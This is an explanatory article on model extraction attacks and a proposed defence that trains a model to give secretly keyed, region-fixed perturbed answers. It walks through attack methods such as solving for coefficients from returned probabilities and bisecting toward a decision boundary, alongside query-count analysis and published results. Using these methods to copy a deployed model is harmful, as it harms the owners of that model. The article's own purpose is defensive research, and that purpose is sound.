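# Hardening models against extraction by random perturbation that makes them less smooth

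## What is model extraction, and where can a defender add a perturbation?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without access to its internals. Usually, a company trains the model, keeps it on its own servers and sells predictions through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program submit inputs and receive outputs. A customer who collects enough answers can train a second model to give the same ones. The literature calls the model under attack the victim and the copy the surrogate.

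Someone who copies a model can stop paying fees for the original and study the copy in private. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that a thief can retrain the copy for harmful purposes, out of reach of the original service's controls. In one proposed defence, the company keeps the interface open but trains the model to give randomly perturbed answers in chosen regions of its inputs, so that its output varies more abruptly and an attacker needs more queries to copy it.

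### An attack on a small classifier

Take a lender's model that reads two numbers about an applicant, income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes s = 6·income − 4·debt − 1 and converts s into a probability of approval, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The attacker does not know the three coefficients. They begin by choosing inputs, here three invented applicants, and collect the answers:

| Income | Debt | Probability of approval | Decision |
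|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.93 | approve |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 | refuse |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | refuse |

Then they train a surrogate g on the pairs, choosing g to minimise the sum of ℓ(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) over all the inputs xᵢ they sent. Here f is the victim, and the loss ℓ measures how far apart two answers are. They can do all of this without knowing how the lender built the model.

How much each query reveals depends on which of the last two columns the service returns. A soft label gives a probability for every class, while a hard label gives only the winning class. With exact probabilities, the attacker can undo the conversion to get s for each applicant and solve three equations for the three coefficients, so three queries are enough. With hard labels, the second and third applicants look alike, although one is a clear refusal and the other nearly passed. The attacker has to search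 for a point where the decision flips by testing the midpoint between an approved and a refused applicant, then repeatedly halving the interval that contains the flip. Ten such queries locate one crossing to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. Hard labels alone can't reveal how steeply the probability climbs on either side.

The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reports that attacks that solve equations from probabilities need one to four queries per parameter, while an early label-only attack on linear classifiers needs at least eleven. Neural networks can't be reduced to so few equations, but probabilities still give the attacker a better surrogate than labels do for the same number of queries.

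The plane of income and debt is this model's feature space, where we measure how far apart two examples are. The line 6·income − 4·debt = 1 is its decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Larger models also have a feature space and a decision boundary, but these are harder to draw. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point with 150,528 coordinates, and engineers often measure distance in a network's internal representation instead of in raw pixels. The boundary is then a folded surface that no one can map by halving intervals. The attacker samples the boundary and relies on the victim model being smooth, which means it behaves similarly between the samples.

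### What a query budget buys

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can send. Fees, daily caps and the risk of being noticed limit it. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) measured what an attacker can achieve with different budgets. The victim was a 34-layer network that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with 93.61% test accuracy. The attacker saw only hard labels, but had the victim's training images, used the same architecture, and started from weights trained on another large image collection.

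| Queries | Surrogate is right | Surrogate agrees with victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79.35% | 78.74% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 87.24% |
| 10,000 | 91.91% | 90.51% |
| 20,000 | 94.73% | 92.39% |
| 45,000 | 96.67% | 93.50% |

Most of the gain comes early. The later rows show a copy that outperforms its original, presumably thanks to the head start.

These numbers are for a well-equipped attacker. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 attacks on image classifiers and groups what an attacker may know under the victim's data, outputs and architecture. In the CIFAR-10 tests, an 18-layer surrogate trained with 45,000 queries reached 95.29% accuracy when the queries were the original images, 89.43% when they came from a related public collection and only 77.10% when they came from an image generator. Inputs unlike anything the victim trained on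 are called out-of-distribution queries, and many defences rely on attackers having to use them.

The attacker's training method matters as much. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) copied another CIFAR-10 classifier by training the surrogate on images they had not queried as well as those they had. That surrogate reached 87.98% accuracy with 250 queries, while ordinary training reached 86.51% with 4,000. Since a better training method needed sixteen times fewer queries, it might more than cancel out a defence that only doubles the number required. Language classifiers seem no safer. Experiments in *Model Privacy* (2025) rebuilt undefended ones to similar accuracy, with queries amounting to 5% of the original training sample.

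### Accuracy, fidelity and exact weights

The last two columns of the CIFAR-10 table measure the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity. For N test inputs xᵢ with true classes yᵢ, accuracy is the share for which the surrogate's prediction g(xᵢ) equals yᵢ, and fidelity is the share for which it equals the victim's prediction f(xᵢ). If the victim makes errors on these inputs, a surrogate can't be perfect on both measures, because perfect fidelity requires repeating those errors.

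*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the difference with a linear classifier much like the lender's. The victim's boundary is a straight line that misclassifies four points. A slightly tilted line that gives every point the same label as the victim does is a faithful copy. A line that classifies those four points correctly is a more accurate model but a less faithful copy.

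Trained surrogates tend towards accuracy even when the attacker isn't aiming for it. In the 45,000-query attack above, the surrogate reproduced 98.44% of the victim's correct answers but only 21.13% of its mistakes. Jagielski and Carlini's team looked for the limit of fidelity on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, by repeating the attack with the victim's exact training set and changing only the random choices made in training. Fidelity reached only about 93.4%. Anyone testing a defence on fidelity should compare the result with such a ceiling, because a surrogate may disagree with its victim on 7% of inputs even without the defence.

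The measure that matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to stop paying for the service wants accuracy and has no reason to copy the lender's mistakes. Someone planning a further attack wants fidelity, for example to use the copy to craft an input that will also fool the original.

The most ambitious attacks aim to recover the victim's weights, the numbers that training sets. The victim's answers alone can never determine these exactly. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive c and dividing the weights out of it by c leaves every answer unchanged. The attainable goal is functional equivalence, which means building a copy that agrees with the victim on every possible input.

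Because attackers have different aims, a defence can stop one and have little effect on another. The weight-recovery method of Jagielski and colleagues relies on tiny differences between outputs given in 64-bit precision. Perturbing the probabilities, truncating the list of probabilities, or returning only hard labels each defeated it, but these measures only weakened attacks that train a surrogate. Hard labels no longer reliably prevent weight recovery, since *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up recovery from labels alone by several orders of magnitude on small networks. A defence that perturbs the probabilities but never changes the top class has no effect on an attacker who trains on hard labels, because the training set is the same with or without it.

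If the owner adds small irregularities to the victim model's answers, a surrogate that smooths over them loses fidelity but may lose no accuracy, since the irregularities were never part of the task. To hurt a thief who wants accuracy, the perturbations must cause the surrogate to make errors on inputs the thief cares about, not just be hard to reproduce.

Jagielski and Papernot argue that it may be impossible to prevent accurate and faithful copying of some models if the attacker has enough queries and the victim answers them accurately. A defender's realistic goal is therefore to make copying harder.

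### Two places for the perturbation

The victim is a model f with weights θ. An answer-time defence does not change θ. The server computes f(x; θ), adds a perturbation ε(x) and returns the sum. A training-time defence changes the weights to some θ′, chosen so that f(x; θ′) contains the perturbation in the regions the owner picked and stays close to f(x; θ) elsewhere. The server then returns f(x; θ′) without adding anything.

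The lender's third applicant has a probability of 0.45. If the server adds the perturbation at answer time, it might draw +0.07 and return 0.52, which flips the decision, then draw −0.04 on a second request and return 0.41. If the owner adds it in training, they would draw the perturbed values beforehand, say 0.52 for this applicant and 0.37 for a close neighbour, and fit the model to them. The trained model would then return 0.52 for this applicant every time, which matters for whether an attacker can remove the perturbation by asking repeatedly. The original formula could not learn these values, because its three coefficients describe one even slope. The owner would need a more flexible model, such as a small neural network, with enough spare capacity to fit the bumps.

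In practice, the defender chooses between retraining the model and delaying its answers. Perturbing the weights doesn't change the amount of arithmetic per query, so customers wait no longer, but the owner has to retrain the model before deploying it and again whenever it changes. A defence applied at answer time can be added to a finished model and removed the same day, but it does extra work on each query, from a quick matrix multiplication to running a separate detector for suspicious queries. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence of this kind, compares the statistics of incoming queries with those of the training data and needs no training.

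*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception to the rule about delay. It trains replacements for the deployed model to agree with the original on ordinary data and to be hard for a simulated attacker to copy. This is a training-time defence, but it deploys several replacements with different architectures and averages their outputs, so every query runs through all of them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that an earlier defence built on several models also needs extra compute and storage.

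### How the field sorts defences

Zhao and colleagues divide defences into attack detection, ownership verification, attack prevention and combinations of these. Detection means monitoring queries for signs of copying. Ownership verification gives the owner evidence after the theft, for instance through a watermark that survives into the surrogate. Prevention is meant to make copying fail or become harder.

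Wang and Luan group detection and verification together as passive defences and treat prevention as active. They divide prevention into output perturbation and training-time defences, which is also the difference between the lender's two options. In their scheme, training a model to give perturbed answers in chosen regions is a training-time defence, even though its output is perturbed. Its place in the scheme of Zhao and colleagues is less clear, because their headings under prevention include data perturbation, model modification and adversarial training, and the method has elements of each.

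A defence's label matters mainly because it determines how the defence should be tested. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences for large language models in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* and chose not to combine the results into one score. They judge a query detector by how well it separates attack traffic from ordinary use, and a watermark by whether it can still be detected in the trained surrogate. For defences meant to spoil the copy, they train one surrogate on clean answers and another on protected answers to the same queries, then measure how much capability and fidelity the second has lost. A defence that trains perturbations into the victim needs this last test, at several query budgets, because the claim being tested is about how many queries a good copy takes.

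## Why should a smooth model be easier to copy?

An attacker queries a model on some inputs and has to guess its answers to the rest. If the output changes slowly, each answer is also a good guess for nearby inputs, so the attacker can predict many outputs from a few answers. The proposed defence makes those guesses worse by making the output change abruptly in places. How many extra queries the attacker needs depends on how steep and how large the changes are, and on how many dimensions the inputs have.

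### Measuring smoothness

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. In other words, L is the steepest slope found anywhere in the function, and a smooth function has a small L.

If debt in the lender's model is fixed at 0.5, so that only income varies, the score is s = 6·income − 3. The probability of approval rises fastest at an income of 0.5, where its slope is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. So L is 1.5, and a change of 0.1 in income can move the probability by at most 0.15.

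If debt varies too, L rises to about 1.8. Suppose the owner trains the model to output the perturbed values from the earlier example, 0.52 for one applicant and 0.37 for a close neighbour. If the two applicants are 0.02 apart, the slope between them is 0.15/0.02 = 7.5, so L more than quadruples.

One steep spot sets L for the whole function, even if the function is nearly flat everywhere else. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) uses a local version, in which the inequality only has to hold in some neighbourhood of each point. This version suits a defence that perturbs chosen regions, because the defence raises the local constant there and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

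The wider Hölder class contains the functions for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖^α, where C is a constant and 0 < α ≤ 1. Setting α = 1 gives the Lipschitz functions, and a smaller α admits rougher ones. With C = 1, the outputs for two inputs 0.01 apart can differ by at most 0.01 if α = 1, but by up to 0.1 if α = 1/2. The square root function is infinitely steep at zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L, but it satisfies the inequality with α = 1/2.

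A network with ReLU activations consists of finitely many flat pieces, so its L is always finite. A defender who trains perturbations into such a network can make L very large, but the network will still be Lipschitz.

### From one answer to a query count

Suppose the attacker knows that L = 1, sends an input x₀ and gets back 0.60. Every input within 0.1 of x₀ must then have an answer between 0.50 and 0.70. If L = 2, answers within 0.1 of x₀ can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.80, and the narrower range is guaranteed only within 0.05 of x₀.

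The simplest surrogate built on this idea is a nearest-neighbour copy, which returns the recorded answer of the closest queried input. Assume that each input has d coordinates between 0 and 1 and that the service returns exact probabilities. The attacker spreads n queries over a regular grid with n^(1/d) points along each axis, so neighbouring points are n^(−1/d) apart. No input is then farther than (√d/2) · n^(−1/d) from a query. The copy's error is at most L times that distance, so its squared error is at most

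(d/4) · L² · n^(−2/d).

Setting this equal to a target e and solving for n gives

n = (d/4)^(d/2) · L^d · e^(−d/2).

The factor (d/4)^(d/2) depends only on the dimension and equals 1 when d = 4. Suppose d = 4 and e = 0.01, so that the copy is never off by more than 0.1. At L = 1 the attacker needs 10 grid points per axis, or 10⁴ = 10,000 queries. At L = 2 they need 20 per axis, or 160,000 queries. Doubling L multiplies the number of queries by 2^d, which is 16 in four dimensions and about 1,000 in ten dimensions.

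These query counts guarantee the error bound at every input. An attacker who only wants an average squared error of 0.01 needs about a ninth as many queries, but raising L from 1 to 2 still multiplies the number of queries by 16.

A cleverer learning method doesn't improve the rate in the worst case. For Hölder functions, exact answers and queries chosen in advance, *Model Privacy* proves that the squared error of the best possible attack shrinks as n^(−2α/d). With α = 1 this is the nearest-neighbour rate. (The theorem hides L inside its constants, so the factor L² comes from the grid argument above.)

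The accuracy of a copy is limited because the model's output can rise and fall between two neighboring query points. If the slope is at most L and the points are a distance h apart, this bump can be about Lh/2 high. An attacker who never queries inside the bump gets the same answers whether or not it exists, so no learning method can detect it from those answers. A defender who trains perturbations into the model is trying to create such bumps.

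Smoothness can also mean having several derivatives, and this affects the number of queries much more than L does. *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation* (DeVore, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) gives the best rate for functions with s derivatives. In the simplest case the error falls as n^(−s/d) when answers are exact, and noise adds a term that shrinks more slowly. In four dimensions with e = 0.01, and ignoring constants, an attacker needs 100 million exact queries if the function has one derivative and 10,000 if it has two. So a model whose slope changes slowly is easier to copy, and perturbations that break up this regularity might force the attacker to make more queries than the change in L suggests.

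### Where the formula overstates the cost

The formula gives the number of queries needed to copy the hardest function in a class, not the number needed for a particular network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so at L = 1 and e = 0.01 the formula gives more than 10^3072 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues' attacker trained a surrogate to 91.91% accuracy with 10,000. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and trained networks are far more regular than the worst function the inequality allows.

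Dissanayake and Dutta found a gap in the same direction on a much smaller scale. They proved that, for a classifier whose approval region is convex, the share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the original shrinks as n^(−2/(d−1)). The measured error fell faster than that on two real datasets, one of census incomes and one of home-equity loans.

A steep function can be simple. An attacker who solves equations, as in the attack on the lender's model, can recover a straight line from two queries whether its slope is 1 or 100. Raising L only helps the defender if the steepness comes from irregularities that the attacker can't describe with a short formula.

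The size of the irregularities also matters. Suppose a function in four dimensions has L = 1, and we add a ripple, 0.01·sin(100u), where u is the position along the function's steepest direction. The ripple's own slope reaches 1, so L can double, which raises the formula's query count from 10,000 to 160,000. But the ripple never shifts an answer by more than 0.01, so it adds at most 0.02 to the difference between two answers. A nearest-neighbour attacker can therefore keep the total error within 0.1 by spacing queries closely enough to keep the error on the smooth part within 0.08. That takes 12.5 points per axis, or about 24,000 queries, which is 2.4 times the original number instead of 16 times. The increase only gets close to sixteenfold when the ripple reaches about ±0.05, which is half the error the attacker will accept and also affects the answers honest users receive.

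When the service returns only hard labels, the difficulty of copying depends on how convoluted the decision boundary is. L is also the wrong measure here, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no finite slope. Dissanayake and Dutta analyse a service that gives each refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, meaning the nearest input that the service would have approved. They divide the input space into small cubes, and k is the number of cubes that the boundary crosses. Each of these cubes has some chance that a random query returns a boundary point inside it, and v is the smallest of these chances. The chance of reconstructing the whole boundary from n queries is then at least 1 − k(1 − v)^n.

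Suppose each query is equally likely to land on any of the k boundary cubes, so v = 1/k. With 100 cubes, the attacker needs about 760 queries for a 95% chance of success. With 200 cubes, they need about 1,650. In this setting, doubling the length of the boundary slightly more than doubles the number of queries needed, which is far less than the factor of 2^d that the Lipschitz argument gives.

### What a neural surrogate learns first

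Attackers usually train a neural network rather than make a nearest-neighbour copy. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias.

The victim's function can be treated as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. Training shrinks the surrogate's error on each wave at a different rate. In the standard simplified analysis, which treats a very wide network as almost linear in its weights, the fraction of the error left on a wave after t training steps is e^(−λt), where λ is generally smaller for faster waves. If a slow wave has λ = 0.01 and a fast one has λ = 0.0001, then 500 steps leave less than 1% of the error on the slow wave but 95% of the error on the fast one.

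An attacker who stops training at this point has copied the smooth part of the victim and almost none of the ripple. They need more queries and more training to recover the ripple if they want fidelity, but not if they only want accuracy, because spectral bias has already smoothed it away. This is probably the biggest weakness in the argument that a less smooth model is harder to steal.

Training for longer does not always recover the ripple, because the queries may be too sparse to show it. Suppose the attacker sends ten evenly spaced queries per unit of distance and the victim contains a wave with nine cycles per unit. At those ten points, the wave has exactly the same values as an upside-down wave with one cycle per unit. A surrogate biased toward slow patterns will learn the slow wave, which the victim does not contain. Through this effect, called aliasing, the perturbation harms the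 copy, including at inputs between the queries. If the queries are randomly spaced instead, the ripple looks more like noise, which the attacker may be able to average out.

Spectral bias also affects the owner, because the victim is usually a neural network too. It will learn its original task before it learns fine perturbations, and fitting the perturbations takes extra training and capacity.

### Tests on adversarially trained models

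If smoothness makes copying easier, making a model smoother should help a thief. The earliest evidence comes from adversarial training, a defence against adversarial examples. These are inputs with small alterations, often invisible to people, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The owner adds such inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Researchers usually expect this to make the model smoother, because it learns to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each training input.

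*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) compared how easily an attacker could copy models with and without adversarial training. For SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers, the victims were nine 34-layer networks. One had ordinary training, and the other eight had adversarial training, using two methods of generating the altered images at four strengths each. The attacker didn't have the victim's data or know its architecture. They sent the victim unrelated photographs from ImageNet, recorded the probabilities it returned, and trained a different type of network on the photographs and probabilities.

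| Queries | Surrogate accuracy, ordinary victim | Average over eight adversarially trained victims | Range over the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.17% | 61.93% | 59.36–65.39% |
| 25,000 | 71.65% | 75.05% | 72.08–78.12% |
| 50,000 | 84.29% | 85.56% | 84.07–86.76% |

Fidelity followed the same pattern. At 15,000 queries, the surrogate agreed with the ordinary victim on 57.50% of test images and with the adversarially trained victims on 59.73% to 65.83%.

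The average gap shrinks as the budget grows, from 4.8 percentage points to 3.4 and then 1.3. At 50,000 queries, one of the eight adversarially trained victims gave a slightly worse copy than the ordinary victim. This is what one would expect if smoothness mainly saves queries, since an attacker with plenty of them can learn the details of a less smooth model anyway. The saving here is modest. Interpolation between the rows suggests that the attacker would have needed about 32,000 queries on the ordinary victim to match what 25,000 achieved on the average adversarially trained one.

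Khaled and colleagues did not measure the smoothness of any victim, so the results can't show that it caused the difference. Adversarial training also changes the probabilities a model returns, which the attacker used as training data. The published SVHN figures don't show how much results vary between repeated runs, which matters when the gaps are this small. Two of the eight victims have identical results to the last digit at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a copying error.

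*SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, notes that earlier work did not explore the reasons for the effect. It conjectures that an adversarially trained model gives uniform answers to neighbouring inputs, so copying it takes fewer queries. This is an informal version of the nearest-neighbour argument, and the survey did not test it.

A later test gives mixed support. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) copied adversarially trained models on four datasets and varied the strength of that training. They also measured correct fidelity, which is how often the victim and the surrogate are right when they agree.

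- On census records, fidelity rose slightly with stronger training, from about 95% to 98%, and correct fidelity stayed stable.
- On Fashion-MNIST, fidelity rose to about 96%, while correct fidelity fell from about 88% to 82%.
- On photographs of faces, fidelity rose from 88% to nearly 100%, while correct fidelity fell from 84% to 66%.
- On CIFAR-10, fidelity at the strongest setting was about 87%, roughly 8 points higher than at a weaker one, but the victim's own accuracy was only about 62%.

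Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make decision boundaries more predictable and therefore easier to copy. They add that the effect could come from weak training, a problem the result on faces illustrates. A damaged classifier that gives almost every face the same answer is trivial to copy, and copying it would give nearly perfect fidelity along with poor accuracy. An owner has little reason to worry about the theft of such a model, and its fidelity score is weak evidence on whether smoothness makes a good model easier to steal.

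### A test that varied the Lipschitz constant

Dissanayake and Dutta came closer to testing the claim itself. They trained several victims with the same architecture, three hidden layers of 20, 10 and 5 units, but varied the penalty on large weights. A weaker penalty generally allows larger weights and a steeper function. The surrogate had two hidden layers and the same penalty for every victim. They estimated each victim's L by multiplying the spectral norms of its weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

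For the same number of queries, the surrogate's fidelity tended to be lower when the victim had a larger estimated local Lipschitz constant. This agrees with a bound that the paper derives. Suppose the surrogate matches the victim exactly at a set of points, and every point on the victim's decision boundary lies within δ of one of them. Then the two models' outputs on that boundary differ by at most (γ_victim + γ_surrogate)·δ, where each γ is a local Lipschitz constant. A larger constant for either model loosens the bound.

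The experiment supports the direction of the effect but can't show how large it would be in a deployed system. The networks had only a few dozen hidden units, and the attacker received counterfactual explanations, which reveal points close to the boundary and which many services don't provide. Multiplying spectral norms gives an upper limit on L that can be far above the true value. A lighter penalty on weights may also make the boundary more intricate, as well as making the slopes larger. Most importantly, these victims were steep because of how they learned their task, not because an owner had added random perturbations, which an attacker might find easier to smooth away.

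## How can a model be trained to give perturbed answers in chosen regions?

The owner starts with a finished model, f₀, and trains a second model to give f₀'s answers shifted in a pattern only the owner can predict. Customers and attackers query the second model. No published paper appears to have tested this exact method, but several designs share parts of it, and short calculations give its main properties.

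### The recipe

1. Divide the feature space into cells. For the lender, whose applicants are points in a square of income and debt, the cells can be smaller squares.
2. Use a secret key to pick the cells to perturb.
3. Use the same key to give each picked cell c a fixed offset δ(c), such as +0.1 or −0.1. All other cells get an offset of zero.
4. Generate many inputs z and label each one with the target t(z) = f₀(z) + δ(c(z)), where c(z) is the cell that contains z.
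5. Train the served model on these targets together with the original training data.

A hash function can turn the key and a cell's position into an offset. The offsets look random, but the same key and position always give the same offset, so the owner only has to store the key. Someone who knows the offsets of a thousand cells but not the key can't predict the offset of another cell. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) uses the hash function BLAKE3 in a similar way to generate noise for the outputs of language models.

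An applicant's probability of 0.93 can't rise by 0.1, because it would exceed 1. The owner can avoid this problem by shifting the score s instead. Shifting the score by 0.4 moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.1, but it moves a probability of 0.93 up by only about 0.02 or down by about 0.03. The perturbation is therefore largest for borderline applicants.

A grid of squares works for inputs with two coordinates but not for an image with 3,072, where even cutting each coordinate in half gives 2^3072 cells. The owner can instead divide the model's internal representation space, for example by picking a few thousand reference points in it and assigning each input to the point nearest its representation. The representation has to come from f₀ and stay frozen, because the served model's representation changes during training, which would move the cells.

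*QUEEN* (2024), a defence applied at answer time, defines regions in a representation of this kind by computing a centre for each class. If a query lies farther than a set radius from the centre of its predicted class, the server moves the query's representation in small steps, stops just before the predicted class would change, and returns the probabilities for that point.

### The loss

Suppose there are N original training examples xᵢ with true classes yᵢ, and M generated inputs zⱼ. The served model's weights θ minimise

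J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + λ · (1/M) Σⱼ (f(zⱼ; θ) − t(zⱼ))².

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which measures the model's error on real examples. The second measures how far its answers are from the shifted answers. The owner chooses the second term's weight, λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

To see what λ does, replace the first term with the squared distance from f₀'s answers and let both terms cover the same inputs. At an input where f₀ returns p₀, the model then picks the p that minimises

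(p − p₀)² + λ(p − p₀ − δ)²,

which is p = p₀ + δ · λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the model learns half of each offset, and with λ = 4 it learns 80%. An owner who wants to serve offsets of ±0.1 at λ = 4 should therefore train on ±0.125.

In this simple case λ only rescales the offsets, so the owner could get the same result by choosing smaller ones. λ matters more when the two terms cover different inputs. Real examples cluster around the inputs customers send, while the generated inputs can fill every chosen cell. The first term then reduces the perturbation near real examples and has little influence elsewhere, so λ controls how much of the perturbation customers see.

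### Why noise on individual labels doesn't work

It would be simpler to forget the cells and add independent random noise to each training label. But a model trained with squared error learns the average label. Suppose the correct target at some input is t, and each label is t + ε, where ε averages zero. The expected loss for predicting p is

(p − t)² + Var(ε).

The noise adds a constant to the expected squared error that does not depend on the prediction p, so the best prediction is still the original target t. If an applicant's target is 0.45 and the noisy labels are 0.55 half the time and 0.35 the other half, predicting 0.45 gives an average squared error of 0.01, while predicting 0.55 gives 0.02.

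A real applicant usually appears in the data once, with one label. The model then averages the noise across neighbouring examples, because a smooth model has to fit nearby labels together. If 25 training examples lie close together, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.1/√25 = 0.02, a fifth of the 0.1 the owner added.

Flipping class labels at random has a similar effect. Suppose there are K classes, and the owner replaces each training label, with probability r, by one of the other K − 1 classes chosen at random. A class with true probability p keeps its label with probability p(1 − r), and gains flipped labels from the other classes with probability (1 − p) · r/(K − 1). Adding these gives the new probability,

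p(1 − rK/(K − 1)) + r/(K − 1).

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is lowest when the model outputs exactly this number. The formula multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so the most likely class stays the same as long as r is below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With ten classes and a fifth of the labels flipped, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.72 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.06.

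Randomly flipping a fraction r = 0.2 of the lender's labels would multiply every slope by 1 − 2r = 0.6. The steepest slope would fall from 1.8 to about 1.1, so random label noise makes the model smoother, whereas the owner wants it less smooth.

These calculations assume that the network can't fit every label separately. A large network that trains for long enough often can, and may memorise the noise. In *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (Wu, 2024), the server passes its probabilities through a matrix that adds noise, in the hope that the attacker's surrogate overfits the noisy answers and does worse on new inputs.

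An owner could instead draw each noisy label once and train the victim until it reproduces all of them. But the victim would memorise the noise only at the training points, and the owner would not control its outputs between them. Overfitting can also reduce the victim's accuracy on new inputs, which is the effect Wu intends it to have on the surrogate.

Offsets fixed by region don't have this problem. If all 25 examples in a cell carry the same +0.1, averaging them still gives +0.1.

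### A worked example

The lender's square divides into 2,500 cells with sides of 0.02, 50 along each axis. The key gives each cell an offset of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, and for simplicity the offsets apply directly to the probability.

Suppose two applicants both have a debt of 0.71, but the first has an income of 0.61 and the second has an income of 0.63. The original model scores them 0.455 and 0.485 and refuses both. If the first falls in a +0.1 cell and the second in a −0.1 cell, the served model returns 0.555 and 0.385, so it approves the applicant with the lower income and refuses the other.

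Each answer an honest user gets is shifted up or down by 0.1, so the mean squared change is 0.1² = 0.01. If the owner perturbs only one cell in four, the mean drops to 0.0025.

At a border between cells with opposite signs, the target jumps by 0.2. A neural network with ReLU activations is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump with a ramp. If the ramp runs from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next, its slope is 0.2/0.02 = 10. If the network keeps each offset constant across the middle half of its cell, the ramp is only 0.01 wide and its slope is 20. The original slope can add up to 1.8 to either figure, so L rises from 1.8 to between about 10 and 22.

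A perfect copy now has to include 2,500 signs that no formula predicts. An attacker who has worked out f₀ and the grid can read off each sign with one soft-label query, because the answer is 0.1 above or below the expected one. A perfect copy therefore takes about 2,500 queries instead of three. An attacker who doesn't know the grid and queries at random will have missed about 37% of the cells after 2,500 queries, and needs around 21,000 to see them all.

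There is less to learn when the served model returns only hard labels. With an offset of 0.1, its label can differ from f₀'s only where f₀'s probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. These points form a strip along the decision boundary that covers about 13.5% of the square, or some 340 cells.

These counts matter only to a thief who wants fidelity. 2,500 queries is few compared with the 45,000 in the CIFAR-10 attack, but the number of cells grows quickly with more inputs, to 125,000 with three and 6.25 million with four.

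### The owner has to learn the same function

The served model is also a neural network, so the 2,500 arbitrary signs are as hard for it to learn as they are for the surrogate. But the owner can generate 250,000 inputs, 100 for each cell, and compute their targets from f₀ and the key using some processing time, while the attacker has to pay for every answer.

This advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and the same cell size, there are about 10^17 cells. No owner can train on examples from all of them, so they can perturb only a limited number of regions.

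The network's size also limits how many offsets it can store. As a rough rule, a network needs one weight for each arbitrary value it stores. A victim with a million weights can't hold many more than a million offsets, and it needs most of those weights for its real task. An attacker who knows the cells can learn one offset from each soft-label query, so the number of offsets the victim can store also roughly caps the number of extra queries the attacker would need.

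Spectral bias slows the owner's training as well as the attacker's. One remedy is to give the network units that already oscillate. *Method for making a machine learning model more difficult to copy*, a patent from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, describes a similar approach without offsets. Each unit in a network passes its input through an activation function, and most networks use functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. NXP's method randomly mixes these with functions that rise and fall repeatedly, such as the sine. In one version, fewer than half the units use the sine. The owner then trains the network on its ordinary data.

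NXP states that the mixture does little harm to the model's accuracy and that a copy is less accurate than the original, but gives no figures. The copy's lower accuracy is weak evidence that the method works, since copies of undefended models are usually less accurate than their originals. The method also has no training target for where the network should be rough, so any extra wiggles appear wherever the training data allow them. NXP relies partly on attackers not knowing which units use which function, but a surrogate only has to match the victim's answers, and an attacker who suspects sines can use them too.

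### Flipping labels and switching models

Shi and Sagduyu (2017), in *Evasion and causative attacks with adversarial deep learning*, proposed changing a few of a classifier's labels so that an adversary could not reliably infer the classifier. Oliynyk and colleagues describe this as flipping labels in the training set, which would make it a very early training-time defence.

The formula for flipped labels suggests that if the owner flips a few labels at random, a model that doesn't memorise the flips becomes slightly flatter but keeps its boundary. To move the boundary in a particular region, the owner has to concentrate the flips there. In a cell where every example belongs to one of two classes, the model's answer changes only if more than half of the cell's labels are flipped.

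A related defence protects a radio transmitter that uses a neural network to judge whether a channel is free. An adversary observes when it transmits and trains a model to predict its behaviour. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (2019), the transmitter deliberately makes a few wrong transmissions, chosen using the network's confidence, to spoil the adversary's training data. It maintains its throughput despite these errors. This defence alters decisions as the transmitter makes them, without changing the network's weights.

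Another way to fix perturbations by region is to let the attacker's queries define the regions. Eidem and Jacobson (2018), in *Preventing reverse engineering of black-box classifiers*, describe a service that watches for suspicious customers, such as those who send unusually many inputs. For a small fraction of these customers' queries, it returns either a wrong label close to the right one or a vaguer label, such as "cat" for a picture of a tiger. The service stores the features of the inputs it mislabelled so that it can withhold the true label when a duplicate or near-duplicate arrives later. Eidem and Jacobson report no tests of the method.

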